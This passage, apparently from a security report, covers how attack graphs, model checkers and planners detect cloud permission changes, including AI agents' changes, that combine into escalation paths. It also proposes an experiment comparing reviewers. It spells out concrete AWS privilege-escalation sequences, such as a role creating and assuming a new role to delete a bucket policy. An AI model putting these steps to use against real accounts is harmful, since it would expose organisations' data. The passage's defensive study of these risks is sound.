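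Logins are the hardest of these to deal with because a login and a permission change can open a path together. In the company example, suppose the agent has made only change 1, and an administrator who is allowed to use A and is not one of the 400 staff sometimes logs in to the build server and leaves a credential there. The login appears in 6 of 30 daily snapshots before change 1 and in 6 of 30 afterwards.

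Before change 1, exposure is 0 every day, because no staff account can get onto the server to steal the credential. Afterwards, it is 30% on the six days with a login and 0 on the other 24. An analyst who compares the baseline with one later day chosen at random has an 80% chance of seeing no growth. One who picks a day with a login might dismiss the rise as noise, since it disappears the next day.

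A better comparison uses the same rule for logins in both months, for example by including a login edge if it appeared on any day of the month. Exposure is then 0 before the change and 30% after it. Since the logins are the same in both months, the growth must come from change 1. The analyst can also keep the old permissions and replace the old logins with the new ones to measure the effect of the new logins alone. Any remaining growth comes from the two together.

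Hourly snapshots of a large network soon become too numerous to analyse one by one. Ngo faced this problem when choosing where to place decoys that detect intruders. One of his methods groups the snapshots and uses representatives of each group, and its placements came close to the best possible. An analyst measuring exposure could sample snapshots similarly, as long as the sample keeps snapshots that include rare logins by powerful administrators.

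It also helps to record how much exposure varies over several weeks when agents make no changes. A rise far outside that range deserves immediate attention, but one within it may still matter. An agent could open a path for one contractor in a week when ordinary variation is far larger than the exposure that path adds, and the replay would still find it.

### Comparing whole attack graphs

Most research on comparing successive attack graphs concerns software flaws and network services, but much of it carries over to permissions. *Change-Point Detection in Enterprise Attack Surface for Network Hardening* (Bopche and Mehtre, 2016) sorts the nodes and edges of two snapshots into added, removed and shared. In its example, a network of four machines gains several vulnerable services, and the number of attack paths rises from 2 to 16. Fixing or stopping one file transfer service would remove eight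 of those paths.

The same three-way division is useful for lists of exposed accounts. If 40 developers gain a path to A while 40 other employees lose theirs, the exposure score doesn't change, but the lists show that 40 people have new access.

Bopche's doctoral thesis, *Attack Graph-based Approaches for Network Security Hardening* (2017), records the comparison in a table called a change distribution matrix. Each row is a condition that exists before the attack, such as an open connection or a software flaw. Each column is an attack step. An entry is 1 if the step needs the condition and the link is new, −1 if the earlier graph already had the link, and 0 if there is no link. In a four-machine example, the matrix has 14 rows and 13 columns, with 12 new links and seven old ones. The method then hides the old links and groups similar rows and columns, so an administrator can see which conditions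 make several new steps possible.

Two of the attack steps in that example exploit an old weakness in a remote login service. The weakness existed in the first snapshot, but an attacker couldn't use it because the login works only between machines that trust each other. A newly installed file transfer service then let the attacker create that trust. Bopche calls such steps "dormant" until another change activates them. An agent's change can likewise make a permission that someone granted years ago exploitable.

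The matrix marks the old weakness with a 1 because its link is new to the attack graph, even though the weakness isn't new to the network. In the build server example, changes 1 and 2 would likewise be absent until change 3 completed a path, because Bopche's graphs show only paths that lead to the target. All three would then appear as new together, even if the first two were weeks old. The matrix would usefully collect all the ingredients of the path in one place, but the analyst would need the change log to date them. After change 4, the matrix would list the ingredients of both paths without showing that {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4} are the combinations that matter.

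The number of new links also measures the distance between the two graphs. In a simulation, Bopche generated a random graph with 100 edges and altered it with increasing probability, and the distance increased with the amount of alteration. The definition nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence that the measure can pick out dangerous changes. Speed is less of a concern, since two related distance measures took 0.42 to 0.63 seconds to compare random graphs of 10,000 nodes, not counting the time to build the graphs.

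The thesis also compares 11 measures on simulated networks to see which ones respond to six kinds of network condition or event, such as the arrival of a vulnerable machine. The percentage of the network that an attacker could compromise responded to only one of the six, while the two distance measures responded to all of them. However, distance scores don't show how many accounts a change exposes. Change 4 increases the distance between the graphs but exposes no additional accounts, and its score could be the same as that of a change that exposes hundreds.

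Bopche also acknowledges that the distances ignore whether an attack step needs all of several conditions or just one, and that they are meaningful only between neighbouring snapshots of the same network. Comparing only neighbouring snapshots means using a rolling baseline, which misses slow growth. The method is therefore most useful for collecting candidate changes, which the analyst can then sort into the sets responsible for the growth.

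### Update the graph after each change

If the company wants to check each change before it takes effect, rebuilding the whole graph every time may be too slow. Updating the existing graph is usually faster, and additions are easy to handle. Spera describes how to add a rule when the search runs forward from what an agent already has. If the agent can't yet meet all the rule's conditions, nothing changes; otherwise, the search continues from whatever the rule provides.

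The backward search for exposure works the same way. The computer keeps a mark on every node that has a path to A. Change 1 adds an edge from the developers to the build server, which has no mark, so the computer stores the edge and stops. It does the same when change 2 adds an edge from the server to the deployment role, because the role has no mark either. Change 3 adds an edge from the role to a program that runs as A, and this program is marked. The computer then marks the role, the server and the 120 developers, in that order, without checking the rest of the company.

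Removing an edge is harder, because a node may have another route to the target. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) handles this with a method called "delete and re-derive". (Datalog is a language for drawing conclusions from facts and rules.) If somebody undoes change 4 when all four changes are in place, the method first removes every mark that might have depended on it, including those on the server and the developers. It then checks whether any of them still has a route, finds the one through the deployment role, and restores the marks. The amount of computation depends on the size of the change, not the size of the whole graph. This advantage shrinks when a change affects much of the graph, such as removing a group to which every employee belongs.

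Graph databases offer a simpler option. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) describes a clinic's network and a patient's network whose connections change. After each change, the method reruns the query that built the attack graph and merges the results into the existing graph, creating only the missing nodes. It puts the new nodes in a separate category so an analyst can find them later. But it has to repeat the process for each target, and merging alone doesn't delete a path that a change has closed.

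*Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026) describes a cloud security system that updates whenever a published software flaw or a company resource appears or disappears. The system finds the rules that the change could affect instead of checking every rule against every resource. This reduced the matching work for each change by a factor of 12.8 with artificial data and 340 with a real catalogue of flaws. The company resources were artificial in both tests, and the system matches flaws to machines but doesn't search for attack paths. The figures therefore show only that incremental updating can save a lot of work.

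Each node and edge in Pathak's graph also carries two kinds of timestamp, one for when it existed in the cloud and one for when the system observed it. If a collector gains access to an account in June and finds a permission from March, the graph can record both dates. An analyst tracing growth could then separate paths that opened in June from paths that only became visible in June.

### Paths that no single snapshot contains

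Even frequent snapshots can miss an attack that takes several days. Suppose the company lets developers use the build server on Monday and withdraws the permission that evening. On Wednesday, the agent makes changes 2 and 3. Neither day's snapshot has a path to A. But an intruder with a developer's account could have left a program running on the server on Monday, and on Wednesday that program could assume the deployment role and take over A.

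Ngo models such attacks by recording when each edge exists. A path counts only if an attacker can use its edges in order, with no step earlier than the one before it. The route through the build server counts because the developers' edge exists on Monday and the other two exist on Wednesday. If changes 2 and 3 had been in place only on Monday, and the developers had gained access on Wednesday, there would be no path, but a graph that merged the week's edges would still show one.

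Ngo developed the model for logins, but it also suits the temporary permissions that an agent might grant to finish a task. The model assumes that an intruder keeps control of each machine or account until the next edge appears. If the company erases and rebuilds the server every night, a program the intruder installed on Monday is gone by Wednesday, so the analyst should count only paths that an intruder could complete within a day.

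## Check for paths in which an attacker changes permissions along the way

An attack graph built from a snapshot shows what principals can do with the permissions they had when the snapshot was taken. But a principal that is allowed to edit policies can create edges that aren't in the graph. AI agents that administer systems often have such permissions, because changing access is their job. An intruder who takes over one of these agents may therefore be able to create a new attack path by changing permissions, and then follow it.

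AWSHound has a composite edge for creating a role, attaching policies to it and then assuming it. This edge covers one such case, but only because the tool's developers anticipated that combination. *SkyEye* notes that commercial cloud tools mostly look for predefined errors, such as unused credentials, and often can't model an escalation that takes several steps. To find unanticipated combinations, a program has to work out how each step would change the permissions and what the attacker could do next.

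### A role that can't edit itself

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives the example of an AWS account with a role called dept2/Admin and a storage bucket called "classified". (IAM is AWS's system for managing permissions.) The role may create, edit and assume any role whose name begins with "dept2/", but as a precaution, its policy denies it these actions on itself. The bucket's policy lets roles whose names begin with "dept1/" read the files and denies everyone else.

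Each policy looks reasonable, but an intruder with dept2/Admin's credentials can read the files in five steps:

1. Create a new role whose name begins with "dept2/".
2. Give the new role full rights over storage buckets.
3. Assume the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy, including its denial.
5. Read the files.

The permission covers every role name that fits the pattern, including unused ones, but the precaution protects just one existing role. A graph of current permissions has no node for the new role. A semantic diff of dept2/Admin's policy could show that dept2/Admin is allowed to manage dept2 roles, but not that this lets it reach the bucket, which the policy doesn't mention.

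In another of their test cases, the intruder doesn't need to edit any existing policy. The bucket admits roles whose names begin with "dept2/", and the intruder controls dept1/Admin, which can create roles with any name. The intruder creates a role with a dept2 name, assumes it and reads the files. If an agent could create and assume roles but not attach policies to them, AWSHound's composite edge wouldn't apply, but this attack would still work.

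### Monotonicity and deny rules

Many attack graph tools avoid much of this difficulty by assuming monotonicity, which means that no step takes away an ability the attacker already had. Under this assumption, a step's preconditions stay true once they are met, and no precondition can require that something be absent. Ammann and colleagues used the assumption to shrink their attack graphs.

The saving is enormous. One of their examples has three computers, 60 facts that can each be true or false, and 30 possible attack steps. The facts have 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. With monotonicity, a program can start from the facts that are true at the outset, apply every step whose preconditions hold, add the results, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. With *A* facts and *E* steps, it needs at most about *A* rounds of *A* × *E* checks:

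*A*² × *E* = 60² × 30 = 108,000

Doubling the number of facts would square the number of combinations, but only quadruple the number of checks.

Ammann and colleagues knew of exceptions but thought them harmless. For example, one attack crashes the remote login service it exploits, so the attacker loses the use of it. But the attacker now controls the machine and can usually restart the service.

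Deny rules in cloud permissions are a more serious exception. Shevrin and Margalit point out that attaching a single policy can give an attacker new permissions and take away existing ones. Suppose a role can use the encryption key for a company's backups but can't read the backup files. It can attach a policy that allows reading the files but denies using the key. The role never has both of the permissions it needs to read the backups at the same time, but a monotonic search would keep both and wrongly report that the attacker can read them.

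Deleting a policy can also take permissions away from the attacker, because it removes whatever the policy allowed along with whatever it denied. An attacker may need to give up some permissions to gain more later. Shevrin and Margalit don't report how many of the attacks they found depended on this, so it is unclear how often assuming monotonicity would give a wrong answer in AWS.

### How the model checker searches

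Their program instead keeps track of everything an attacker's requests could change. The organisation's state includes its users, groups, roles, buckets and other resources, along with their policies. It also includes blank slots for a fixed number of resources the attacker might create. The attacker's state consists of the current request and a list of principals whose credentials the attacker holds.

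Each policy is in its original form, updated or deleted. The program assumes that an attacker who can rewrite a policy will make it as permissive as possible, so it needn't consider every possible text. A policy then allows a request if it is

not deleted and (updated or its original statements allow the request)

A policy denies a request only if the policy is unchanged and one of its statements denies that request. AWS's rules for combining policies then determine whether the request succeeds.

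Shevrin and Margalit wrote rules for how each of about 60 AWS actions changes these states. Rewriting a role's policy marks that policy as updated and leaves the others unchanged. Assuming a role adds it to the attacker's list of credentials. Replacing the code of a small program that runs under the role, then running it, has the same effect, because the new code can print the role's credentials. Most other actions, such as reading a file, don't help the attacker get further and matter only as possible targets.

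An attacker can invent any number of names, so the program stores only which policy patterns each name matches. It treats "dept1/Alice" and "dept1/Bob" as the same name if no policy distinguishes them, since an attack that works with one will work with the other. Extra rules exclude impossible names, such as one that begins with both "dept1/" and "dept2/". The problem then consists only of true-or-false variables, which solvers can handle quickly.

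The analyst also supplies a target property, a statement that becomes true if the attack succeeds, such as "the attacker reads a file in the classified bucket". To look for an attack with *k* requests, the program builds the formula

start(*s*₀) and step(*s*₀, *s*₁) and … and step(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) and target(*s*ₖ)

where each *s* is the combined state of the organisation and the attacker. Any solution that a solver finds spells out an attack request by request. If there is none, the program adds another step and tries again, up to a limit that the analyst chooses. This is called bounded model checking. In the dept2/Admin example, the formulas for one to four requests have no solution, and the formula for five gives the attack listed above.

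The analyst can name the starting principal or leave it open. Naming an agent's role tests whether the target is within the agent's privilege reach, including through permissions it could grant itself. If the start is open, the program can exclude each attack it finds and search again, which builds a list of the principals that can reach the target. An exposure score calculated from that list accounts for edges the attacker would create.

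### Speed and results in a large bank's accounts

To measure speed, Shevrin and Margalit planted known attacks in data from a large financial institution's AWS organisation. In single accounts with 200 to 700 resources, an ordinary laptop found every planted attack of one to five steps in under 40 seconds. A two-step attack between accounts took longer to find as they added accounts:

| Accounts searched | Seconds |
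|---|---|
| 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 63 |
| 20 | 84 |
| 40 | 149 |
| 80 | 389 |

The paper's abstract says the method can search tens of accounts in under a minute, which is somewhat optimistic given these figures. Converting names to true-or-false variables made the search much faster. A version that used ordinary text failed to finish within 20 minutes once there were 20 or more accounts.

These times are for finding one attack on one target, so checking hundreds of targets after every change could take hours. Barnett and colleagues' tool for combining AWS policies answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds. It is much faster partly because it treats the policies as fixed and doesn't search for ways to change them.

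A field test used the institution's pre-production configuration, which had about 100 accounts with around 300 resources each. Its security team submitted 141 requests to find out who could perform a given action on a storage bucket or message queue. The program found at least one attack path for 99 of them. Of all the paths it found, 60% had one step, and two paths had five. Shevrin and Margalit classified all the results as correct, and they had also replayed detected attacks in a test environment.

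They estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing, rather than counting cases that the security team confirmed. They treated every path of two or more steps (40% of the total) as a real attack and added an unspecified share of the one-step paths. Many of the one-step paths belonged to principals that were supposed to have access.

Shevrin and Margalit say that some of the errors were impossible to detect with other tools or by eye, but they didn't test this, and nobody ran a line diff or a semantic diff on the same policies for comparison. One finding involved a deny rule that somebody had apparently copied from another account without changing the account number, so it blocked nothing in its new location. A careful reviewer might have noticed that. Evaluating the current policies should also find the one-step paths, without a search over changing permissions. The strongest evidence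 for the method is therefore the 40% of paths with several steps, and it is still unknown how many of those a good reviewer would have caught.

The repairs were often simple. Changing a single policy usually removed most of the attack paths to a given target.

### Test a proposed configuration offline

The program reads the configuration from a file, so an analyst can apply an agent's proposed changes to a copy and search it for attack paths before the changes take effect in AWS.

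Suppose dept2/Admin can't yet create roles, and an agent proposes to give it that permission. The analyst runs the same search on the current file and on a copy that includes the new permission. If only the second search finds an attack, the proposed change made it possible, at least within the chosen number of steps. If both searches find one, the analyst needs to list all the attacks in each file, because the first attack found may predate the change and hide a new one.

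Finding no attack is weaker evidence than finding one. The field test limited the search to ten steps, and 42 requests returned no attack. Shevrin and Margalit concluded that those targets were unreachable, but the search alone couldn't prove this because it would have missed any attack that needed 11 steps. The longest attack it found had five steps, so a limit of ten leaves a sensible margin.

A monotonic search doesn't need such a limit, because it stops when there are no new facts to add. When an attacker can lose permissions as well as gain them, the number of possible states is far too large to serve as a useful limit. K-induction can sometimes rule out longer attacks by proving that whenever the last *k* steps are safe, the next one must be safe too. Shevrin and Margalit removed k-induction from their program to concentrate on finding attacks.

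Even a proof would cover only what is in the model. If the model allows for only one new role, it will miss an attack that needs two. It will also miss attacks that use an action nobody has modelled, so the list of actions needs regular updating. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) announces a catalogue of AWS permissions that allow escalation, which could supply some of the missing actions.

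The model can also report attacks that wouldn't work. It ignores firewalls and assumes that an attacker can log in remotely to any virtual machine. If it doesn't recognise a condition in a policy, it still applies a grant but ignores a denial, much as AWSHound does. Shevrin and Margalit say that their model is neither complete nor sound, meaning it can miss real attacks and report impossible ones.

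### Planning the cheapest attack

*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) describes CloudExploit, a tool that treats the same problem as one of automated planning. The planner receives a starting state, a list of actions and a goal, and looks for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Every action counts as one step, which discourages the planner from adding pointless ones such as reading a public file.

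The state is a set of entries of the form (identity, permission, object). If identity *i* can assume role *j*, it gains all of that role's permissions:

new state = old state ∪ {(*i*, *p*, *x*) for every (*j*, *p*, *x*) in the old state}

A second rule adds the permissions that an identity may grant. Neither rule removes anything, so this part of the model is monotonic. In one attack that CloudExploit found in a real company, a user could assume one role and, through it, a second. The second role could attach an administrator policy to the first, so the user could make the first role an administrator and then use its new rights.

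Although permissions only accumulate under these rules, finding the attack that takes the least effort can still be hard. Suppose an attack needs 20 permissions, and various roles each hold some of them. Finding the fewest roles that together hold all 20 is the set cover problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Kazdagli and colleagues use set cover to prove that finding the least-effort attack is NP-hard.

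CloudExploit analysed the AWS configurations of 14 companies and found 507 users without administrator rights who could carry out at least one of six kinds of attack. These included encrypting data for ransom, deleting resources and copying sensitive data to a public bucket. Only three of the companies had users who could raise their own privileges. Most of the attack plans had two or three actions, but CloudExploit counts choosing the compromised user as an action. One three-action plan consists of selecting a user, activating a permission the user already has, and deleting a bucket. Shevrin and Margalit would count this plan as a single step.

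Some of the 507 users may also be harmless. In one company, many users could copy supposedly sensitive data that turned out to be artificial and intended for software developers. Kazdagli and colleagues found that PMapper, an open-source tool that maps how AWS users and roles can gain one another's rights, flagged far fewer users. But PMapper looks only for privilege escalation, while the 507 cover all six kinds of attack, so the totals don't show which tool is better at finding privilege escalation.

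CloudExploit solved 19 of the 31 escalation exercises in a public set. The other 12 involved AWS services that its developers had left out to save memory. The developers also had to split large organisations by account, and sometimes by groups of users within an account, so the tool could miss paths between accounts. It doesn't model creating a role or deleting a bucket's policy, which are two of the five steps in the dept2/Admin attack. Shevrin and Margalit's method handles both those steps and paths between accounts. CloudExploit's main advantage is that it can favour some attacks over others, such as those with fewer steps.

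*Efficient IAM Greybox Penetration Testing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes TAC, another tool, which can search without seeing the whole configuration. It is designed for customers who don't want to show all their policies to an outside security company. TAC sends one query at a time, such as whether a certain role has a certain permission, and a trained neural network chooses the next query. After each answer, TAC works out which permissions the attacker could obtain, including those gained by changing the configuration. A permission's status can change from "unknown" to "obtainable" but never back, so TAC also relies on monotonicity. Hu and colleagues couldn't compare TAC with Shevrin and Margalit's program, which wasn't publicly available.

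Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied how permissions actually changed for accounts that belong to programs instead of people in a large Azure organisation. The method groups accounts that have identical permissions in a snapshot, then follows how they move between sets of permissions over time. It looks for "privilege circuits", groups of permission states that accounts keep returning to. An agent that repeatedly gains a powerful role for a task and then gives it up could form such a circuit, even if most snapshots show it without the role. Parisel reports that this history reveals persistent escalation patterns that analysis of a single moment misses. A model checker could start from each state in the circuit, including the brief ones in which the agent has the powerful role, and search for attacks that are possible only at those times.

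## Test whether the graph finds weakening that diffs miss

An attack graph is worth building only if it reveals dangerous combinations of changes that a reviewer would miss. Recent studies measure how often AI agents widen permissions, and a few tests measure how accurate attack graphs are. None of the studies below measures how many of these dangerous combinations reviewers miss.

### How often agents widen permissions

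Many organisations describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files that software uses to set everything up. Engineers call this infrastructure as code, and agents write a growing share of it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review) to such files on GitHub. Requests with signs of an agent's work rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. Most of these came from a developer's own account, and only traces in the saved changes showed that an agent had been involved.

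Barrak and colleagues used a language model to label the changes and corrected the totals using a human-checked sample. They estimate that 14.2% of these undisclosed agent requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% of openly agent-made requests and 9.8% of requests made by people. The margins of error are too wide to show that agents differ from people. The rate was 24.1% among agent requests that added resources to existing infrastructure.

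These percentages count any growth in access, whether or not it was excessive. Many of the grants were presumably necessary, since a new service usually needs some permissions. But they may be hard to spot, because the median undisclosed agent request changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for a person's. Within the same repository, reviewers merged undisclosed agents' permission-widening requests almost as often as people's.

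Researchers need a standard for judging whether a configuration is too permissive, and Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used templates written by people. Shaw ran three security scanners, programs that search configuration files for known bad settings, on 1,196 templates written by language models and 634 written by people. Small files tend to have more findings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' templates had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as people's. The ratio was 4.9 for templates with a single resource, which reviewers may barely glance at. It fell to 1.4 for those with 20 or more, where the difference between models and people could be due to chance.

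Shaw acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open remote-login port, so many findings show only that the model followed instructions. Every model still did worse than people when those prompts were excluded, but only 15 prompts left security entirely to the model, too few to measure its defaults. The human templates came from three public repositories of production-style and reference examples, which may be tidier than an ordinary company's files. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the best available.

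The prompt greatly affects how many AI-written templates pass a security scan. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 AWS tasks. When the prompt didn't mention security, almost no template passed either of two scanners, Trivy and Checkov. When it listed the scanners' rules in detail, 92.5% of the templates from the best model, Claude Opus 4, passed Trivy, but only 23.1% passed Checkov. The percentage of agents' configurations reported as insecure therefore means little without the name of the scanner.

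Models also make mistakes when they write access policies. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) cites an earlier study in which AWS policies written by models tended to allow too much, largely because the prompts were vague. In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), newer models inferred the access rules of 228 software projects from their code, comments and documentation. The resulting policies gave the expected decision on at least 98% of test requests in the policy language OpenFGA, 82% to 87% in Cedar, and 76% to 80% in Rego, where decisions more often depended on many conditions at once. These scores count wrongly allowed and wrongly refused requests together, so they don't measure excess access. Between 41% and 56% of the policies people had already written for the projects failed their language's own validity check.

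All of these studies evaluated each pull request, template or policy separately. None followed a long series of changes to one system, so none could measure how often agents' changes combine to open an attack path.

The breaches that these and related papers cite predate today's agents. Mostofa and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data through a download link whose access token gave full control of a storage account. Checking the token's permissions could have caught that. In the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which *SkyEye* recounts, a misconfigured firewall let an attacker obtain a server's AWS credentials, and those credentials gave access to about 106 million customer records. A reviewer who checked only the firewall or only the credentials' permissions would have seen just part of that path.

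### An attack graph tested against real attackers

In November 2012, two teams from Sweden's defence research agency and armed forces spent 48 hours attacking the networks of eight fictitious organisations. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared the results with the predictions of MulVAL, the logic-based tool described earlier. To their knowledge, nobody had tested an attack graph tool against observed attacks before.

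The networks contained 199 target machines running old and poorly updated software. Scripts imitated office workers who opened every attachment. MulVAL received the firewall rules and a vulnerability scanner's list of software flaws, and produced 495,360 attack paths. The teams, who used only publicly known tools and exploits, took full control of 40 machines:

| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Attackers succeeded | Attackers did not succeed |
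|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL rated as impossible to compromise, but only 8% of those it rated as possible. The 80 machines in the second group included 6 of the 40 that the attackers took over, whereas 80 machines picked at random would have included about 16.

MulVAL missed 34 machines for two reasons. The scanner had failed to report the flaw that the attackers used on each one, but adding those flaws to MulVAL's input corrected only seven predictions. For the other 27, MulVAL predicted that an attacker could run programs but not gain full control, because it treated network attacks as giving only limited rights. After Sommestad and Sandström corrected that too, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes, but it also predicted success on the vast majority of the machines that nobody took over.

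The count of missed machines is firm, but the 74 apparent false paths are only an upper limit on false predictions. The attackers had two days and rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's paths on those machines. Another team, or the same team with another week, might have succeeded on some of them.

Applying these figures to BloodHound would be unfair because an identity graph is built from group memberships and permissions in the directory itself, which is far more reliable than guessing at software flaws with a scanner. Still, both of MulVAL's errors have counterparts in identity graphs. Incomplete collection leaves out edges, and a wrong edge rule misrepresents what a permission lets its holder do. Either can make a sound search algorithm give the wrong answer.

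### Missed and false paths in cloud tools

Newer tests plant known weaknesses in AWS accounts and count how many each tool finds. Datadog Security Labs reported in December 2025 that 27 of the 65 escalation methods in its catalogue (42%) were not detected by any open-source tool it evaluated.

haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) gives results for individual tools. The author wrote one of the tools, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the 57 test paths from that tool's own catalogue. The other 32 came from a public set by the security company Bishop Fox. Separating the two groups shows how much the choice of test matters:

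| Tool | Bishop Fox's 32 paths | cloud-audit's 25 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Prowler | 31 | 6 |
| cloud-audit | 28 | 25 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 0 |
| PMapper | 14 | 5 |
| CloudFox | 1 | 3 |

Prowler found more than twice as many of Bishop Fox's test paths as PMapper did, which shows that a graph doesn't always beat a simpler check. PMapper builds a graph of who can become an administrator, while Prowler mostly compares policies with a list of dangerous permissions. Most of the test paths consist of one principal with one such set of permissions, so a list is well suited to finding them.

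PMapper did better than Prowler on chains of roles. Three of the 57 paths depend on a named principal being allowed to assume a role, directly or through other roles. PMapper found all three and Prowler found none. This fits the case for attack graphs, but three paths are very few. Two of them come from cloud-audit's catalogue, and the other begins with a user who was already an administrator in the test account.

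Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, a September 2021 comparison of four tools, explains why some tools miss risky combinations of permissions. Suppose one policy lets a user attach powerful roles to new machines, and another lets the same user start machines. Together they let the user start a machine and act with the powerful role, but a tool that reads one policy at a time finds nothing wrong with either. Cloudsplaining and AWSPX both worked this way. AWSPX displays its results as a graph, but it still missed these combinations because it didn't combine permissions from separate policies when it built the edges.

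The tools supported between 14 and 22 of the 31 methods that Bishop Fox tested. In 2026, haitmg.pl marked PMapper as missing nine methods that the tool had been credited with in 2021, although it had only moved from version 1.1.3 to 1.1.5. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because haitmg.pl searched each tool's output for matching names, which it acknowledges was error-prone. It first credited CloudFox with 36 paths, but the corrected total was 4.

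False paths received less attention. haitmg.pl counted only misses, so a tool that reported every user as a threat would have scored 57 out of 57. Bishop Fox described several causes of false paths. None of the four tools fully evaluated the conditions in policies, and only PMapper accounted for organisation-wide limits. Cloudsplaining would report a path even when a separate policy denied it.

Missing prerequisites can also cause false alarms. Datadog Security Labs gives the example of permission to replace the code of Lambda functions, which is useless to an attacker if the account has no functions. If the functions run without a role, the attacker gains no new permissions, and if nothing runs the altered function, the new code never executes. A tool that draws an edge from the permission alone will be wrong in all three cases. An agent could later open the path by creating a suitable function,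 so the tool may give a false alarm at first and then no alarm when the path opens.

These cloud tests are also less independent than they look. The person who wrote Datadog's catalogue also created Bishop Fox's test paths, and haitmg.pl reused those paths. Datadog sells cloud security products, and haitmg.pl tested its author's own tool. None of the three tests included BloodHound. The field test described earlier, at a financial institution, was more realistic, but its researchers were judging their own program.

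### A fair comparison on the same changes

None of these studies gave the same series of changes to reviewers using a line diff, a semantic diff and an attack graph. The claim that graphs reveal what diffs miss therefore rests on examples and on reasoning about how paths form. Both are good reasons to believe such cases exist, but neither shows how often a competent reviewer would miss one.

An experiment could measure this. Researchers would build a test company in AWS and write 1,000 changes for reviewers to judge, in a realistic order:

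| Kind of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 820 | A new employee gets access to a team folder |
| Harmful alone | 40 | Anyone on the internet can read a payroll file |
| Harmful together | 100, forming 20 pairs and 20 triples | A build server can assume a role that another change makes powerful |
| Weaker without a new edge | 40 | A log is kept for a week instead of a year |

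The harmless changes should include many genuine grants of access, so that a reviewer with a semantic diff can't score perfectly by objecting to every grant. Some should also be near misses, in which a denial or a permissions boundary blocks the last step of an apparent path, to expose tools that ignore such limits. Some combinations should consist of consecutive changes, and others of changes made weeks apart.

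Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) could supply some of the combinations. It offers more than 100 deliberately weak AWS environments, some with multi-step or cross-account attack paths. Each includes a script that carries out the attack, so researchers can confirm that a path is real by running the script, which avoids the uncertainty over MulVAL's 74 machines. They would have to split each environment into separate changes that look ordinary.

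But tool developers can study a public collection and add rules for everything in it. A tool tested on cases its developers already know can get a perfect score, as cloud-audit did with 25 out of 25 on its own catalogue. At least half of the combinations should therefore be new, and the people who write them should not know which edges the tools support.

The researchers would randomly assign working administrators to use a line diff, a semantic diff or an attack graph. Another group would get all three, because a company that buys a graph tool will probably keep reading diffs. Each person should be in only one group, because someone who has already seen a combination of changes will recognise it. Vatsa and colleagues tested people on only two policy scenarios and recruited them through software engineering networks, so this experiment would also need more scenarios and reviewers with more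 experience.

Everyone would get the same total time, say eight hours for the 1,000 changes (about 29 seconds each), including any time spent reading the graph tool's output. Everyone should also be able to search the full configuration and the earlier changes. If only the graph group could see the unchanged permissions, the experiment would mainly measure the benefit of that extra information.

For each method, the researchers would report:

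- the detection rate, separately for each kind of harmful change
- the number of false alarms per 100 harmless changes
- the delay between the change that completes a path and the alarm

An alarm about a combination should count as a detection only if it names the changes in the combination's responsible set. Otherwise, a vague warning that permissions are growing would earn credit for every combination. An objection to the first change in a pair should count as a detection with no delay if it includes a correct explanation of what that change could later lead to.

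Forty combinations would reveal only large differences. If a group finds half of them, the 95% margin of error is about ±15 percentage points. The experiment could distinguish a detection rate of 40% from 80%, but not 60% from 70%. Halving the margin would take four times as many combinations.

If the graph group found far more combinations than the semantic diff group in the same time, without many more false alarms, the case for the graph would be strong. If both groups found about the same number, the graph might still save work, but it wouldn't reveal anything that a good reviewer with a good diff would miss. If the graph group missed a combination because the graph lacked an edge, the tool needs better rules, but new rules won't help if the tool displayed the path and nobody noticed.

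### Rare combinations make most alarms false

A tool could do well in this experiment and still overwhelm a security team, because harmful combinations are much rarer in real work than among changes that researchers have planted. If *p* is the share of changes that complete a harmful combination, *d* the share of those that the tool detects, and *f* the share of other changes that wrongly set off an alarm, then

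share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a year and 10 of them complete a harmful combination, so *p* is 0.1%. The tool detects nine of the 10. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 9,990 changes, or about 200. The security team gets about 209 alarms a year, and 96% of them are false.

In the experiment, 40 of the 1,000 changes complete a combination, so *p* is 4%. If only combinations are counted, 65% of the same tool's alarms would be real. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure and still badly mislead a customer.

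Reducing false alarms does far more good here than improving detection. With perfect detection, 4.8% of the alarms would be real instead of 4.3%. The effect of the false-alarm rate is much larger:

| Changes that wrongly set off an alarm | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 2% | 200 | 9 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

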